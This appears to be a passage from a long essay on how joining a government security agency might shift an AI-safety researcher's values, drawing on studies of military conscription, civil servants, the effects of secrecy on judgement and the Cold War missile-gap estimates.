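Schult and Sparfeldt (2015), in *Compulsory Military Service and Personality Development*, repeated the comparison using a national survey of men from every type of school, whereas Jackson's team had studied only the most academic type. They found almost the same gap in agreeableness before service, 0.33 standard deviations. The soldiers' average then rose from 5.08 to 5.17 on a seven-point scale, while the civilians' fell from 5.38 to 5.20. Jackson's team had reported the opposite pattern, but changes this small could easily be chance, and a study of only 129 men would usually miss a difference of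 0.11. The study therefore supports the German finding about selection but leaves the one about change in doubt.

*Personality Change Through Military Training in Switzerland* (Heitz, Annen and Bleidorn, 2026), a larger study, does not settle the question. It surveyed 1,191 soldiers and 441 civilians at the start of an 18-week basic training course and three more times over 54 weeks. The soldiers arrived more conscientious and less open-minded than the civilians. During training they gained more than the civilians in extraversion, conscientiousness, emotional stability and self-esteem. After training the two groups changed in similar ways, so the soldiers appear to have kept their extra gains.

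The Swiss study does not confirm the main German result, because agreeableness was not among the traits on which the Swiss soldiers changed differently. The German soldiers had shown no extra gain in conscientiousness or emotional stability. Both studies found that men who enter military service start out less open to new experience, and that training can go with some lasting change in personality, but they differ on which traits change. The Swiss evidence on persistence is also thin, because participation fell from 1,632 at the first survey to 288 at the lowest point. If soldiers who disliked training stopped answering sooner, the remaining responses would make its effects look better and more durable than they were.

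Heitz and colleagues also found no evidence that soldiers who wanted to change their personality changed more than the rest. If wanting to change makes little difference, wanting to stay the same may also make little difference, although nobody has tested that in recruits like Ruth.

### Argentina's draft lottery

For most of the twentieth century, Argentina decided whom to call up by a public lottery based on the last three digits of each man's identity number. The lottery provides the strongest evidence that military service itself can change what people believe. In *The Long-Term Effect of Military Conscription on Personality and Beliefs*, Ertola Navajas, López Villalba and colleagues (2020) emailed survey invitations that did not mention conscription to about 19,000 men born between 1958 and 1976, and received 1,133 completed surveys. Most of those who had served had done so for a year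 from the age of 18, and had left between 24 and 42 years before the survey.

Men whose lottery numbers were called were 39 percentage points more likely to have served. Scaled up as described above, the differences in belief were large. Service raised acceptance of military coups against elected governments by 18 points, from about 6.5% among men the lottery had passed over. It also raised support for a right to bear arms by 15 points, from 16%, and support for compulsory military service by 17 points, from 43%. Averaged over five such questions, service moved men 0.38 standard deviations toward a military outlook. The effect on five personality traits was 0.34 standard deviations. Former conscripts scored lower on tolerance and higher on conservatism and belligerence.

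Ertola Navajas and colleagues also describe these men as more disciplined, more authoritarian, and more willing to justify both violence and interventions in foreign countries. All four differences are in the expected direction, but any of them could be due to chance. Even for coups, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 27 points.

Men born in 1976 help to rule out an effect from the draw itself. They drew numbers but never served, because Argentina abolished conscription after their draw, and the researchers found no difference between those with high numbers and those with low ones. The greater worry is that only 6% of the men invited took part. If former conscripts with strong military views were keener to answer, the results would exaggerate the effect. However, 48.7% of the men who replied had drawn numbers that made them liable for service, compared with 47.7% of the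 population, so being called up does not seem to have made men much more or less likely to respond.

Service changed Argentine conscripts a lot but barely changed American enlistees. One reason may be that the Americans had volunteered and already held many of the army's views, so they had less room to change. Ertola Navajas and colleagues similarly suggest that men who served only because of their draft lottery number were probably easier to influence than volunteers or men who avoided service.

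Ruth chose her job, as the Americans did, but she arrived without the institution's outlook, as many of the Argentines presumably did. If the effect depends on how far a person's views can still shift toward the institution's, the Argentine result may be the better guide to her case. But she is older than the Argentines were, and she can resign. Argentina's recent history of military rule also gave a question about coups a meaning that it would not have in Washington.

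Ronconi and Ramos-Toro (2023) used the same lottery to study national identity in *Nation-Building Through Military Service*, a survey of 3,086 men born between 1944 and 1975. Decades later, service had raised pride in Argentina and attachment to it by 0.23 standard deviations, but had no clear effect on how often men voted or whether they thought tax evasion justifiable. Former conscripts also felt they had more in common with other Argentines and minded less about having neighbors from other social groups. These answers seem at odds with the lower tolerance scores in the earlier study. The two studies asked different questions, which might explain the conflict, since a man might accept neighbors of another religion while disliking people who disagree with him about politics. Neither study tested that explanation.

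Ronconi and Ramos-Toro also found that conscripts seem to have taken on the ideology of the government they served under. Decades later, men who had served under a protectionist government were more in favor of regulation, and men who had served under a pro-market government were more against it. This makes it less likely that their views came simply from drill, hardship or growing up, which were much the same under either government. By the same reasoning, Ruth's views in ten years may depend partly on who runs her agency during her first two years there. Ertola Navajas's team had found no reliable difference between men who served under the dictatorship and men who served under democracy, but their sample was smaller and they had asked about other things.

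Men who had served talked about the army and its values with people they knew more often than other men did. Ronconi and Ramos-Toro suspect that this repetition helped them keep those values, which may be why the change lasted.

### Opinions of the institution and of outsiders

Newcomers can grow fonder of an institution within weeks. *Change in Marine Recruits' Attitudes Related to Recruit Characteristics* surveyed US Marine Corps recruits four times during basic training about the Marines' toughness, spirit and authority, and about their own attachment to the Corps. All four attitudes became more favorable, mostly in the first three weeks. The recruits moved closer to their drill instructors' views on spirit and attachment, and became more enthusiastic than the instructors about toughness and authority. The study had no civilian comparison group, but civilians have little reason to change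 their minds about the Marines in three weeks.

Longer service can have the opposite effect. *The Influence of Military Service on Political and Social Attitudes* (Lippert, Schneider and Zoll, 1978) surveyed 1,288 West German draftees in spring 1972 and 1,016 of them again a year later. By then the men were more willing to take part in politics, felt less alienated from it, and were less inclined to think in black and white. They also thought worse of the Bundeswehr, the West German armed forces. Half called their service more or less meaningless, and 28% found it meaningful.

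The researchers doubted that the army's civics lessons had made the draftees more political. They thought it more likely that the draftees had started talking because they lived closely with people from other backgrounds and had a lot of free time. They had no civilian comparison either, but in 1973 they also questioned 281 men who had just been drafted, to check whether young Germans in general had changed over the year. They ran the first survey two or three months into service because they expected the confusion of the first week to distort the answers. If the Bundeswehr affected recruits as the Marine Corps did, any early surge of enthusiasm happened before that survey.

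Trainor (2004), in *Differential Effects of Institutional Socialization on Value Orientations in Naval Academy Midshipmen*, found that new students at the US Naval Academy already differed from civilian high school seniors in what they wanted from work and what they thought of the military. Students close to graduating were less idealistic than the new students and more realistic about military work. Some of that difference could be because the most idealistic students had dropped out.

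But a person can be disappointed in an institution and still share its view of the world. Ruth could come to think her agency was slow, badly managed and wasteful without questioning whom it considers an enemy. Her friends might hear her complaints and conclude that she still thought independently.

A four-year study of officer cadets in Canada comes closer to her case, because it measured how trainees came to see people outside their group. Psychologists questioned the cadets at the start and end of the program. Cadets from the English-speaking majority became more negative toward French speakers, immigrants and civilians, and more likely to see the economic gap between English and French speakers as legitimate. How much they changed depended on how strongly they identified with Canadian Forces officers halfway through. Growing older would not obviously produce that pattern, so the change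 probably had something to do with becoming an officer.

French-speaking cadets, who were in the minority, did not take on negative stereotypes of French speakers, which suggests that belonging to a group gives some protection against coming to look down on it. An agency's staff may look down on AI researchers who publish worrying results, much as the cadets came to look down on civilians, and a recruit who still thinks of herself as one of those researchers may be slower to join in. But a professional identity is easier to give up than being a French speaker, and Ruth could stop thinking of herself as a researcher within a few years of leaving the field.

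Military life sometimes makes people think better of other groups. Ertola Navajas and colleagues cite a Norwegian study in which male soldiers became more egalitarian about gender after the army randomly assigned them to work with women. At the US Air Force Academy, white cadets who by chance had a black roommate in their first year were more likely to choose one later. Everyone in both cases was already in the institution, so selection into the military can't explain the difference. The people a newcomer works with can apparently push her attitudes in either direction. But in Israel, where a health ranking determined who could serve in combat, researchers found that combat hardened soldiers' attitudes toward the other side and made them less willing to support negotiation. Reading about a rival at a desk, as an analyst does, is a much milder experience than combat.

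### Police officers, caseworkers and European officials

Civilian agencies are closer to Ruth's situation in some ways, because their staff choose the job and go home at night. The political scientist Zachary Oberfield used surveys and interviews to follow new American police officers and welfare caseworkers through their first two years. He also trained and worked as a caseworker. In *Becoming Bureaucrats* (2014), he reports that the recruits' attitudes and motives changed but stayed strongly tied to what they had said at the start. He concludes that an agency's character depends heavily on whom it attracts and hires.

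People's early answers can predict their later ones even when the whole group has shifted. If every officer became five points more suspicious of the public, their ranking would stay the same, and their first answers would perfectly predict their later ones. Oberfield's finding therefore makes it unlikely that police forces and welfare offices get all their employees to think the same way within two years, but it doesn't show how far the whole group might shift, especially over a longer career.

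Liesbet Hooghe surveyed top officials at the European Commission, the European Union's executive body, in 1996 and 2002 and published the results in 2005. Support for European authority was fairly high, but she traced it more to the officials' experiences in their home countries than to their time at the Commission, where one would expect them to learn to put Europe first. The most important factors were whether they had worked in a national ministry, which party they were loyal to, and how their country divided power between its levels of government.

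These officials are the best match for Ruth in education and experience, since they had formed political convictions and often had other careers before reaching senior posts. This suggests that people like them are harder to change than 18-year-olds. But Hooghe relied on comparing officials with different backgrounds and lengths of service, and those who disliked the Commission's outlook may have left before reaching senior posts.

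Zuzana Murdoch, Hussein Kassim and colleagues later addressed this weakness by questioning the same Commission staff in 2008 and 2014. In *Do international institutions matter?* (2019) they reported some evidence that working at the Commission shifts officials toward its outlook. The euro crisis came between the two surveys and could have changed many Europeans' opinions about the Union, wherever they worked. Still, their study is a reason not to treat the Commission as proof that experienced professionals never change.

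### How much is selection and how much is change?

The table sets out what each study found at entry and afterward. SD stands for standard deviation.

| Study | People | Compared with | Different at entry? | Change linked to service | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bachman and colleagues | American enlistees | Men in jobs or college | Yes, most of the gap | Wider gap on military supremacy, little on other questions | Several years after school |
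| Jackson and colleagues | German conscripts | Matched men in civilian service | Yes, 0.29 SD less agreeable | Agreeableness rose 0.11 SD less | Five years after training |
| Schult and Sparfeldt | German conscripts | Men in civilian service | Yes, 0.33 SD less agreeable | None detected | Four years |
| Heitz and colleagues | Swiss soldiers | Weighted civilian group | Yes, more conscientious and less open-minded | Larger gains in four traits, not agreeableness | 54 weeks |
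| Ertola Navajas and colleagues | Argentine conscripts | Men the lottery passed over | No, because of the lottery | Beliefs 0.38 SD closer to a military outlook | 24 to 42 years after service |
| Ronconi and Ramos-Toro | Argentine conscripts | Men the lottery passed over | No, because of the lottery | National values up 0.23 SD, civic values unchanged | Decades after service |
| Lippert and colleagues | West German draftees | Newer draftees | Not measured | More political interest, lower opinion of the army | One year |
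| Trainor | US Naval Academy students | High school seniors and later-year students | Yes | Less idealism about military work | Within the academy |
| Canadian cadet study | Officer cadets | Cadets from the minority | Not the main question | Majority more negative toward outsiders | Four years |
| Oberfield | US police officers and caseworkers | Their own first answers | Yes, and early views persisted | Some, but tied to views at entry | Two years |
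| Hooghe | Senior Commission officials | Officials with other backgrounds | Yes, mostly from national experience | Little | Surveys in 1996 and 2002 |
| Murdoch and colleagues | Commission staff | Their own earlier answers | Not the main question | Some shift toward the institution's outlook | Six years |

Suppose 100 safety-motivated recruits ranked themselves on their first day by how far they shared their agency's outlook, from least to most, and the agency later moved each of them toward that outlook by 0.38, the Argentine figure. The recruit who began in the middle would end up about where number 65 had started. With a change of 0.11, the German figure, she would end up near where number 54 had started. A shift of the Argentine size could change which risks many recruits mention first in a meeting, but most of them would still be recognizably the same people.

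Most of these studies followed people aged about 18 to 22, when opinions may be easier to change than at 35. Soldiers also lived inside the institution. Jackson described basic training as a setting where someone is "actively working to break down anything that's individual about you", whereas an AI researcher goes home each evening and gets no such treatment. These differences suggest that Ruth would change less than a conscript. But most conscripts could talk about their service with anyone and left after about a year, while she may stay for ten.

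None of the people in these studies is known to have joined in order to restrain the institution. Having that purpose might make Ruth more alert to pressure and quicker to resist it. It also makes the most reassuring explanation for soldiers' views, that many already shared the army's outlook when they enlisted, less likely to apply to her. If Ruth ranked loss of control first when she joined and shares her agency's priorities five years later, selection cannot explain the change. It would still be unclear whether she changed her mind because of something she learned or drifted toward the agency's view.

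## What does working with secrets do to judgement?

Many of the reports that changed Ruth's mind are secret, so she can't argue about her work as freely as Argentina's conscripts could argue about the army after they went home. She may be right to rank foreign theft first, but if she is wrong, few people know enough to tell her.

### The rules of cleared work

Even with a clearance, Ruth may read a classified document only if her job requires it, a rule called need to know. Suppose her team handles reports of attempts to steal AI models, while another office runs safety tests on the agency's own AI system. She will see new evidence about theft every week and almost none about loss of control, and colleagues who know that a test went badly may not be allowed to tell her.

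Compartments divide cleared staff further. A compartment is a set of secrets that only people on a particular list may see, whatever clearances others hold. The sociologist Bridget Nolan, a CIA analyst from 2007 to 2011, wrote her dissertation on the National Counterterrorism Center, where analysts from several agencies work together. According to the Federation of American Scientists' account of the dissertation, one analyst lost access to a paper they had written with a colleague because the colleague had put it in a compartment and carried on alone. An analyst can also use a compartment to keep critics from seeing a paper.

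Since the September 11, 2001 attacks, American officials have tried to lower these barriers. The Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Information* describes new laws and regulations meant to make agencies share more information, so that analysts could combine clues from different places. Ruth therefore has more people to consult than an analyst had in 2000, but they all hold clearances.

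Ruth's friends outside can't easily read her drafts, because government reviewers must see them first. Nolan (2018) explains in *Ethnographic Research in the U.S. Intelligence Community* that anyone who signs the nondisclosure agreement must, for life, submit all later writing related to the job to reviewers who look for classified information. At the CIA this covers tweets, résumés and speeches as well as books, and writers need approval before they show the text to friends or colleagues who lack the right clearance. They must also submit any revisions. Ruth therefore can't send the nonprofit a half-formed argument and ask what is wrong with it, although criticism would probably help her most at that stage.

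The reviewers' cuts are also hard to predict. In January 2015 they let Nolan say that her lie-detector test had lasted eight hours. In November 2017 they removed the word "eight" from the same passage, and two days later they put it back. Someone who expects this may decide that outside comments aren't worth the trouble.

Current employees face stricter review than former ones. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Covering the undercovers* (2013) reports that the CIA rejected Nolan's research proposal in 2010, partly over security but also because it was "inappropriate" for a current employee and the public might not understand it. She resigned and hired a lawyer. Five days after the lawyer wrote to the agency, it approved the proposal with tiny changes. A CIA spokesman said that the rules for current staff also protect their job performance and the agency's work, so her resignation had removed many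 of the concerns. Under such rules, Ruth is least free to ask for outside criticism while she still works at the agency, which is when she could act on it.

Cleared Americans must also report close and continuing contacts with foreign citizens. They can keep the friendships, but they have to file paperwork for each one and may face awkward questions when their clearance comes up for renewal. If Ruth has a friend at an AI laboratory in Beijing, she will probably let that friendship lapse first. The rule is reasonable, because foreign intelligence services do recruit people through friends, but it may cut her off from the one person who could tell her that she has misread a Chinese company's plans.

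Secrecy rules can leave cleared staff knowing less than newspaper readers. After WikiLeaks published secret US documents, officials barred many government employees from reading them, and an opinion piece in The American Conservative pointed out that the ban also kept many away from the New York Times. Pentagon analysts were presumably not supposed to know about an American spying campaign against United Nations leaders that newspapers had reported.

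Some officials have tried to counter this isolation. When Mike McConnell was director of national intelligence, he ordered analysts to cultivate outside experts "whenever possible" and set up rewards for doing it well, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *DNI Tells Analysts to Establish Broader Outside Ties*. An outside expert can correct Ruth's understanding of how AI models behave, but can't tell her whether she has read too much into a secret report.

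### Ellsberg's warning to Kissinger

In late 1968, Henry Kissinger was about to enter government and asked Daniel Ellsberg for advice on Vietnam. Ellsberg had worked for the Pentagon and the RAND Corporation, and later became famous for leaking the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the war. He told Kissinger to expect fifteen or twenty clearances higher than Top Secret soon, and described how they would affect him. Mother Jones' *Daniel Ellsberg on the Limits of Knowledge* (2010) reprints the warning from Ellsberg's memoir, *Secrets*.

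Ellsberg said Kissinger would at first be exhilarated by so much new information. Almost at once he would also feel like a fool for having spent years criticizing presidents' decisions without knowing what they knew. He would be stunned that officials he had worked alongside had hidden the information from him so well. The embarrassment would last about two weeks.

After that he would get used to having secret information and forget that he had ever lacked it. He would notice only that most other people didn't have it, and think they were the fools.

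Then Kissinger would find it hard to learn from people without the clearances. Whenever one of them gave him advice, he would wonder whether they would say the same after seeing the secret files. Ellsberg said this was so exhausting that people gave it up and stopped listening. Kissinger would also have to lie to these people about what he knew, so he would focus on what he wanted them to believe and lose interest in whether they were right. He would become "something like a moron", unable to learn even from people with far more experience than he had.

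Ellsberg expected Kissinger to recover partly after two or three years, once he discovered that secret information leaves out a great deal, is often inaccurate and can mislead as badly as a newspaper. Frances, the AI researcher on a two-year detail, might return to her university just before learning this.

The embarrassment Ellsberg describes is a sensible response to learning something. The mistake comes later, when a person decides that someone who lacks one of the facts can't say anything helpful. Suppose an old colleague gives Ruth ten reasons to think that an AI system is unsafe to deploy, and a secret report undermines two of them. Ruth should drop those two and weigh the other eight. But she can't tell her colleague which two the report affects, so she has to sort through them alone, and it is easier to ignore all ten.

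Ellsberg said he had seen this happen to his superiors, his colleagues and himself. He published the conversation more than thirty years later, after becoming a well-known opponent of government secrecy. The Nation's *Who Will Tell the People?* calls his memoir's account of his relations with other people at least open to question. His own life also counts against the bleakest part of the warning. Young men who went to prison rather than accept the draft had no clearances, yet the same review says they affected him deeply.

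### Do people trust information more because it is secret?

Secret files might impress people because of what they contain, or just because they are secret. In *The Secrecy Heuristic*, Travers, Van Boven and Judd (2013) separated these possibilities by giving people the same information and changing only whether it was labelled secret.

In the first experiment in *How secrecy can distort data* (2013), 97 Americans recruited online played State Department advisers and judged whether the United States should support each of four foreign politicians. They read one favorable and one unfavorable fact about each politician. Some were told that the unfavorable facts were secret and the favorable ones public, and the rest were told the opposite. On a five-point scale, average support was 2.53 when the unfavorable facts were secret and 3.01 when the favorable ones were. The labels alone moved the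 recommendations by 0.48 points, or 12% of the scale's range.

Next, 56 undergraduates read two real policy papers that took different sides on a sale of military aircraft between foreign countries. One came from the State Department and the other from the National Security Council (NSC), which advises the president. Students rated the quality of the NSC paper 8 out of 11 on average if they thought it had once been secret, and 6.89 if they thought it had always been public. The gap was again a little over a tenth of the scale.

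The last experiment used a 1978 National Security Council memo about selling fighter jets to Taiwan. People who believed the memo had been secret found it more useful, important and accurate, and thought the council had acted more wisely in relying on it, according to the researchers' description quoted in *Secret Information Is More Trusted* (Schneier, 2013). *Do Intel Analysts Believe Info Is Good Just Because It's Secret?* (Richey, 2013) gives another pair of averages from the research, 7.46 for secret information and 6.93 for public information on an 11-point scale. The gap is only about 5% of the scale. An effect of this size could decide between two closely matched arguments, but it wouldn't make a bad report look brilliant.

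Several of Schneier's readers thought the participants were being reasonable. Officials may write more frankly when they don't expect the public to read them, and someone with access to secrets can draw on public sources as well. Travers and colleagues accept that secret information is sometimes better. So a reader with nothing else to go on should treat the label as weak evidence of quality. But the label should matter less once a reader can examine the argument, and the participants in the last two experiments had the documents in front of them. If Ruth thinks better of a decision to deploy an AI system because officials based it on secret reports, she is giving them credit for evidence she hasn't weighed.

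The label is also less informative than it looks, because officials apply it so often and so quickly. Hathaway (2021) describes millions of people making split-second classification decisions in their daily work. Many secret documents must be dull or trivial, and staff who read them all day may stop being impressed, as Ellsberg expected. None of the experiments tested such staff. Professionals may still favor secret information, though. National Intelligence University (2021), the intelligence agencies' own college, found that the agencies strongly prefer classified information to open sources, which sometimes makes their work less accurate.

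People can trust secret information without liking secrecy. *Public Reactions to Secret Negotiations in International Politics* found that survey respondents generally disliked secret talks between governments, though they minded less if the talks involved sensitive information. Ruth might likewise keep believing that agencies hide too much while trusting the information they hide more than she should.

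### Friends, spouses and colleagues

For her study of the counterterrorism center, Nolan interviewed 20 analysts in the second half of 2010. Most were from the CIA, and their average age was about 32. She also drew on her own experience. In her first weeks, a colleague said her face showed she had been "read in", meaning she had learned Top Secret information. To keep it secret, she had to be evasive, lie occasionally and keep track of a lot. She calls this invisible labor and says it takes a toll. She writes that she related to Ellsberg's account of what clearances do to people. This gives his account some support, but she had read his book, and it may have shaped how she described her own experience.

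Secrecy also made it hard to prepare for the job or ask how things worked. One new analyst didn't know that drivers were supposed to leave their keys on the left rear tire so that an attendant could move the car. The analyst blocked in a senior official who was leaving for a briefing, and an alert about the car appeared on everyone's screen. The analyst told Nolan that such experiences "make you start second-guessing everything you took for granted before". The mistake was minor, but a run of such surprises could humble a recruit much as the puzzling circuit humbled Schein's engineering graduates.

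Nolan's dissertation suggests that the contempt Ellsberg described may come from ordinary pride in one's own organization as well as from clearances. She found that the CIA builds loyalty partly by stressing the weaknesses of other intelligence agencies. CIA analysts looked down on those agencies' staff, who also had clearances and could read many of the same files.

Analysts at the center corrected each other's sentences and demanded reasons for routine actions so often that, in Nolan's view, the extra accuracy stopped being meaningful. A recruit there would get plenty of criticism, but colleagues would probably catch imprecise wording sooner than an assumption the whole office shared.

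*Inside the Inferno* (Wilder 2014), a study in the CIA's own journal, suggests that spouses may be better at pointing out how the job has changed someone. The clinical psychologist Ursula Wilder interviewed 57 people who worked on terrorism, including intelligence officers, journalists and emergency workers. Some could no longer bear public criticism of counterterrorism that they had tolerated or even enjoyed before taking the job, and this distanced them from outsiders. Younger interviewees worried that they would never find a partner except at work. But many also said that spouses and close friends had told them when the job was changing them for the worse. One man's wife told him in very unflattering words what his obsession with the terrorists he was tracking had done to him, and he decided that she was right.

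She didn't need to see his files to notice that. A husband or friend could likewise tell Ruth that she has become scornful of researchers who publish, even if they can't judge her estimate of Chinese hacking. But Wilder's interviewees were not a random sample, and some were journalists, so long hours and violent subject matter may explain the strain better than secrecy does. Claims about how often intelligence officers divorce are no better supported, because the CIA doesn't count divorces, according to ABA Journal's *When a Spy Divorces, Details of the Marriage Often Remain Sealed*.

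Outsiders can pull away too. Nolan cites a 2007 report for which the American Anthropological Association interviewed anthropologists who worked with the military or intelligence agencies. Some had let their membership lapse or avoided conferences where they might have to explain themselves to a hostile audience, and one was called a fascist during a session. If Ruth's old colleagues treat her as a traitor, they will help cut her off from the people most likely to disagree with her agency.

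Psychologists have also studied the strain of keeping personal secrets. Slepian, Halevy and Galinsky (2019) linked secrecy to isolation and fatigue, and proposed that it can tire people even when they are not actively hiding anything in conversation. If so, Ellsberg's exhausting mental exercise would be harder to keep up. But *The burden of secrecy* (2015) failed to reproduce an earlier and more striking result, that people who recalled a big secret judged hills to be steeper, when it repeated the experiment with greater statistical power. Defense secrets also differ from personal ones, such as an affair, because people have official permission to keep them and colleagues to share them with.

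### When the secrets are worth keeping

The philosopher Sissela Bok argued in *Secrets* (1982, not Ellsberg's memoir of the same title) that secrecy in general can damage both how people see a problem and how they reason about it. Her reasoning was that people find many of their mistakes because someone objects. Secrecy shuts out the people who might object, so those who hold a secret can keep stereotyped and mistaken beliefs that nobody examines.

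She held that every lie needs a justification but that some secrets need none. Kirkus Reviews quotes her as writing that secrecy "both protects and thwarts moral perception, reasoning, and choice". Because her argument is about what secrecy does to the people who practice it, readers can easily miss the strongest objection, which is that outsiders may be worse informed than the insiders they hope to correct.

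The 2002 American intelligence estimate on Iraq supports both sides. As Dudding recounts, the secret version wrongly concluded that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction, but it included a dissent. Days before Congress was due to vote on authorizing war, the administration released a public summary that left out every dissent and exaggerated the conclusions. Insiders working in secret had made a serious mistake, as Bok would expect, but anyone relying on the public summary had even less chance of reaching the right conclusion.

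Outsiders' ignorance is worst when they don't know they are missing anything. Pozen (2010), in *Deep Secrecy*, calls a secret deep if officials conceal even that they are concealing something, and shallow if the public knows what kind of information it can't see. The AI companies' progress on breaking encryption was a deep secret for months in 2026. Ruth's friends had no reason to suspect it, so they could not allow for it. With a shallow secret, such as the contents of her files on Chinese hacking, they could at least have argued with her about what would follow if the files showed a sharp rise.

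Secrecy about AI capabilities can also serve safety directly. If a test shows how to get a model to break widely used encryption or help make a dangerous virus, a full report of the test may serve as instructions for doing so. The US government faced this problem when it intervened over the publication of methods for reproducing the H5N1 bird flu virus. A recruit who keeps such a result quiet may be acting on the same concern for safety that led her to join.

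This is a good reason to keep some secrets, but it doesn't answer Bok's argument. The more dangerous a capability is, the stronger the case for hiding it, and the fewer people there will be to notice if officials misunderstand it. It also doesn't justify everything that agencies hide. Nolan cites Steven Aftergood, a critic of government secrecy, who distinguishes genuine national security secrecy from secrecy for political advantage and from bureaucracies' habit of controlling what outsiders learn about them. Outsiders often can't tell which kind they are dealing with, as when CAISI's publications were halted in June 2026.

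### Obeying, approving and being able to check

Ruth's silence might mean only that she is keeping rules she still dislikes. People can do this for years, as Nolan did. She obeyed the reviewers while fighting them, gave up her job to finish her dissertation, and kept submitting her work and complaining about the process. She told the Inquirer that she still respected the CIA and its mission. According to her, former officials who write memoirs often find the reviewers just as frustrating. Someone in this position hasn't drifted, although she may still be absorbed if the rules stop her from raising the alarm.

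There is less evidence that cleared staff come to value secrecy for its own sake. Ellsberg thought they did. In an interview in the National Security Archive, he said that people spend careers proving they can keep secrets, until being trusted becomes part of who they are and they lose sight of wider duties. National Intelligence University likewise says that secrecy has become part of what American agencies do as well as how they do it. But that describes a culture, and nobody seems to have measured people's views of secrecy before they got a clearance and again years later. Nolan left out some details she could probably have published, but she did so to protect her colleagues. If Ruth now despises researchers who publish test results that endanger nobody, she has gone further than Nolan did, and her change would count as value drift.

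Losing the ability to check one's beliefs has the best support of the three, at least in the sense of losing critics. The rules cut off everyone with a clearance, whatever their character or attitude to secrecy, from many people who could correct them. The evidence that they also stop listening to their remaining critics is weaker. It comes mainly from Ellsberg's testimony and from experiments on people who had never held a clearance, and both Ellsberg and the husband in Wilder's study did listen in the end. Even if Ruth reasons as well as she did on her first day, her mistakes about secret matters will tend to last longer. When she feels equally sure of a conclusion from public evidence and one from secret files, she should usually trust the secret one less, because fewer people have had a chance to find flaws in it.

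## How do recruits come to share the agency's view of the adversary?

Ruth may have come to fear China more than uncontrolled AI without anyone lecturing her about China. People who went into security work before her have described coming to share an institution's view of its enemy with little persuasion, because they trusted its figures, learned its vocabulary or got used to its daily work.

### Ellsberg and the missile gap

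As a schoolboy, Daniel Ellsberg wrote an essay against nuclear weapons. In 1958 he spent a summer at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that did most of its work for the Air Force, and in 1959 he joined its permanent staff. In his memoir *The Doomsday Machine* (2017), he says that he and his colleagues believed they were working to save the world. He worked seventy-hour weeks that first summer, reading secret studies. He and another young analyst didn't join RAND's generous pension plan because they doubted they would live to collect it.

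Ellsberg and his colleagues pictured Soviet leaders as Hitler with nuclear weapons, and they feared a surprise attack. The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile in 1957, more than a year before the first successful American test. With several hundred such missiles, it might destroy most American bombers on the ground and leave the United States unable to strike back. Ellsberg told The Real News that he thought any nuclear war would be catastrophic, and that he wanted the United States to be able to retaliate so that Soviet leaders would never start one.

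Ellsberg helped speed up the arms race while still aiming to prevent nuclear war. Once he believed the Soviets were ahead, building American missiles looked like the way to prevent one. Ruth could likewise fear an AI catastrophe as much as ever and still come to favor faster American AI development, if she became convinced that a reckless rival was about to build advanced AI first.

American intelligence agencies disagreed widely about the size of the Soviet force. The CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) lists their forecasts from a year earlier. In June 1961 they issued a joint estimate, the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), in which dissenting agencies recorded their own figures. In September, after new satellite photographs, they issued a correction, which the State Department published as *Strength and Deployment of Soviet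 Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961).

| Who made the estimate | Forecast in 1960 for mid-1961 | June 1961 | September 1961 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIA and the main text of the joint estimates | 150 | 50–100 | 10–25 |
| State Department intelligence | Not given | 75–125, possibly 200 | Accepted 10–25 |
| Army and Navy | 50 | "A few" | Accepted 10–25 |
| Air Force | 200 | At least 120 | About 50 |

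The June figures rested on little direct evidence. The analysts could not confirm the location of any ICBM launch site outside the Soviet test range. They thought they had reasonably good evidence of at least two to four working complexes, and they believed a typical complex had four or six launchers, which makes 8 to 24 launchers. They reached 50–100 mainly by judging how fast the program was moving and how much they had probably missed. The September correction, to 10–25, was close to what the direct evidence had supported in June.

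The services drew opposite conclusions from the failure to find launch sites. The Army and Navy reasoned that the Soviet missile was about twice the size of its American counterpart and needed railways, so a large program should have been visible. Because an intensive search had not found even a probable site, they concluded that there were few or no missiles. The Air Force blamed Soviet secrecy for the lack of sightings and took the secrecy as a sign of how much the missiles mattered to Soviet leaders. It also argued that a country set on dominating the world would want clear military superiority. It listed about twenty more suspected areas and said that if some proved to be mistakes, others would undoubtedly replace them, so by its reasoning no failed search could lower the estimate.

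British intelligence had much the same raw material and estimated ICBMs more accurately, probably because its analysts started from different assumptions. But its estimates of Soviet medium-range missiles were poor for most of the period, so assuming less about the enemy did not always produce better estimates.

American assumptions about Soviet intentions predated the missiles. Garthoff, in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, writes that by mid-1946 American policymakers and intelligence officials fully agreed that Soviet leaders believed history destined them for conflict with the West. By the time Ellsberg reached RAND, this view had been widely accepted for more than a decade. Even people who disliked the alarm over missiles accepted its premise. *Some Animadversions Regarding the Matter of the "Missile Gap"*, a sceptical memo in the CIA's files, complains about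 the amount of talk about the gap's dire implications, but treats it as fact that the Soviet Union would soon have many ICBMs and the United States few.

The official estimates were more cautious than the people who relied on them. *National Intelligence Estimate*, a 1960 document since published by the State Department, called its figures for later years highly tentative. But Ellsberg recalls hearing his Air Force colleagues call the Army and Navy's lower estimates treasonous, because they thought those services were trying to hold down the Air Force's missile budget. The Air Force had an equally strong financial reason to find many Soviet missiles.

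According to The New York Review of Books, Ellsberg's father resigned from an engineering job in 1949 because he wanted no part in building the hydrogen bomb. He didn't tell his son until 1978, when he explained that he hadn't been able to discuss it with his family because they weren't cleared.

### What the correction changed

Ellsberg was working at the Pentagon in September 1961 when someone told him about the new estimate, which he wasn't cleared to know. He says the Soviets turned out to have four ICBMs. He couldn't tell RAND, because he and his colleagues there would all have lost their access to secrets.

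The declassified September estimate doesn't contain Ellsberg's figure of four. It gives 10 to 25 launchers, and the low end allows for a few at the test range and perhaps one complex elsewhere. But four fits what the agencies learned later. In October 1963, according to an estimate released by the State Department, they believed the Soviets had put their first type of ICBM on only four launchers at one complex. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* says only two were in place by the end of 1960. Ellsberg was probably right about the missiles in the field, even if he misremembered the document.

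Some of his other figures are too high. He recalls that in 1961 the CIA estimated about 120 Soviet ICBMs and the State Department about 160. Both numbers are well above the agencies' main estimates that June, though the State Department allowed for as many as 200. He may have been remembering older forecasts. He also says he was told that the head of Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bomber force, believed the Soviets had 1,000, but no agency's estimate for that year came close. In his memoir he says the United States had about 40 ICBMs, a lead of ten to one. If the Soviets had 10 to 25, the United States still led, but by between 1.6 and 4 to one.

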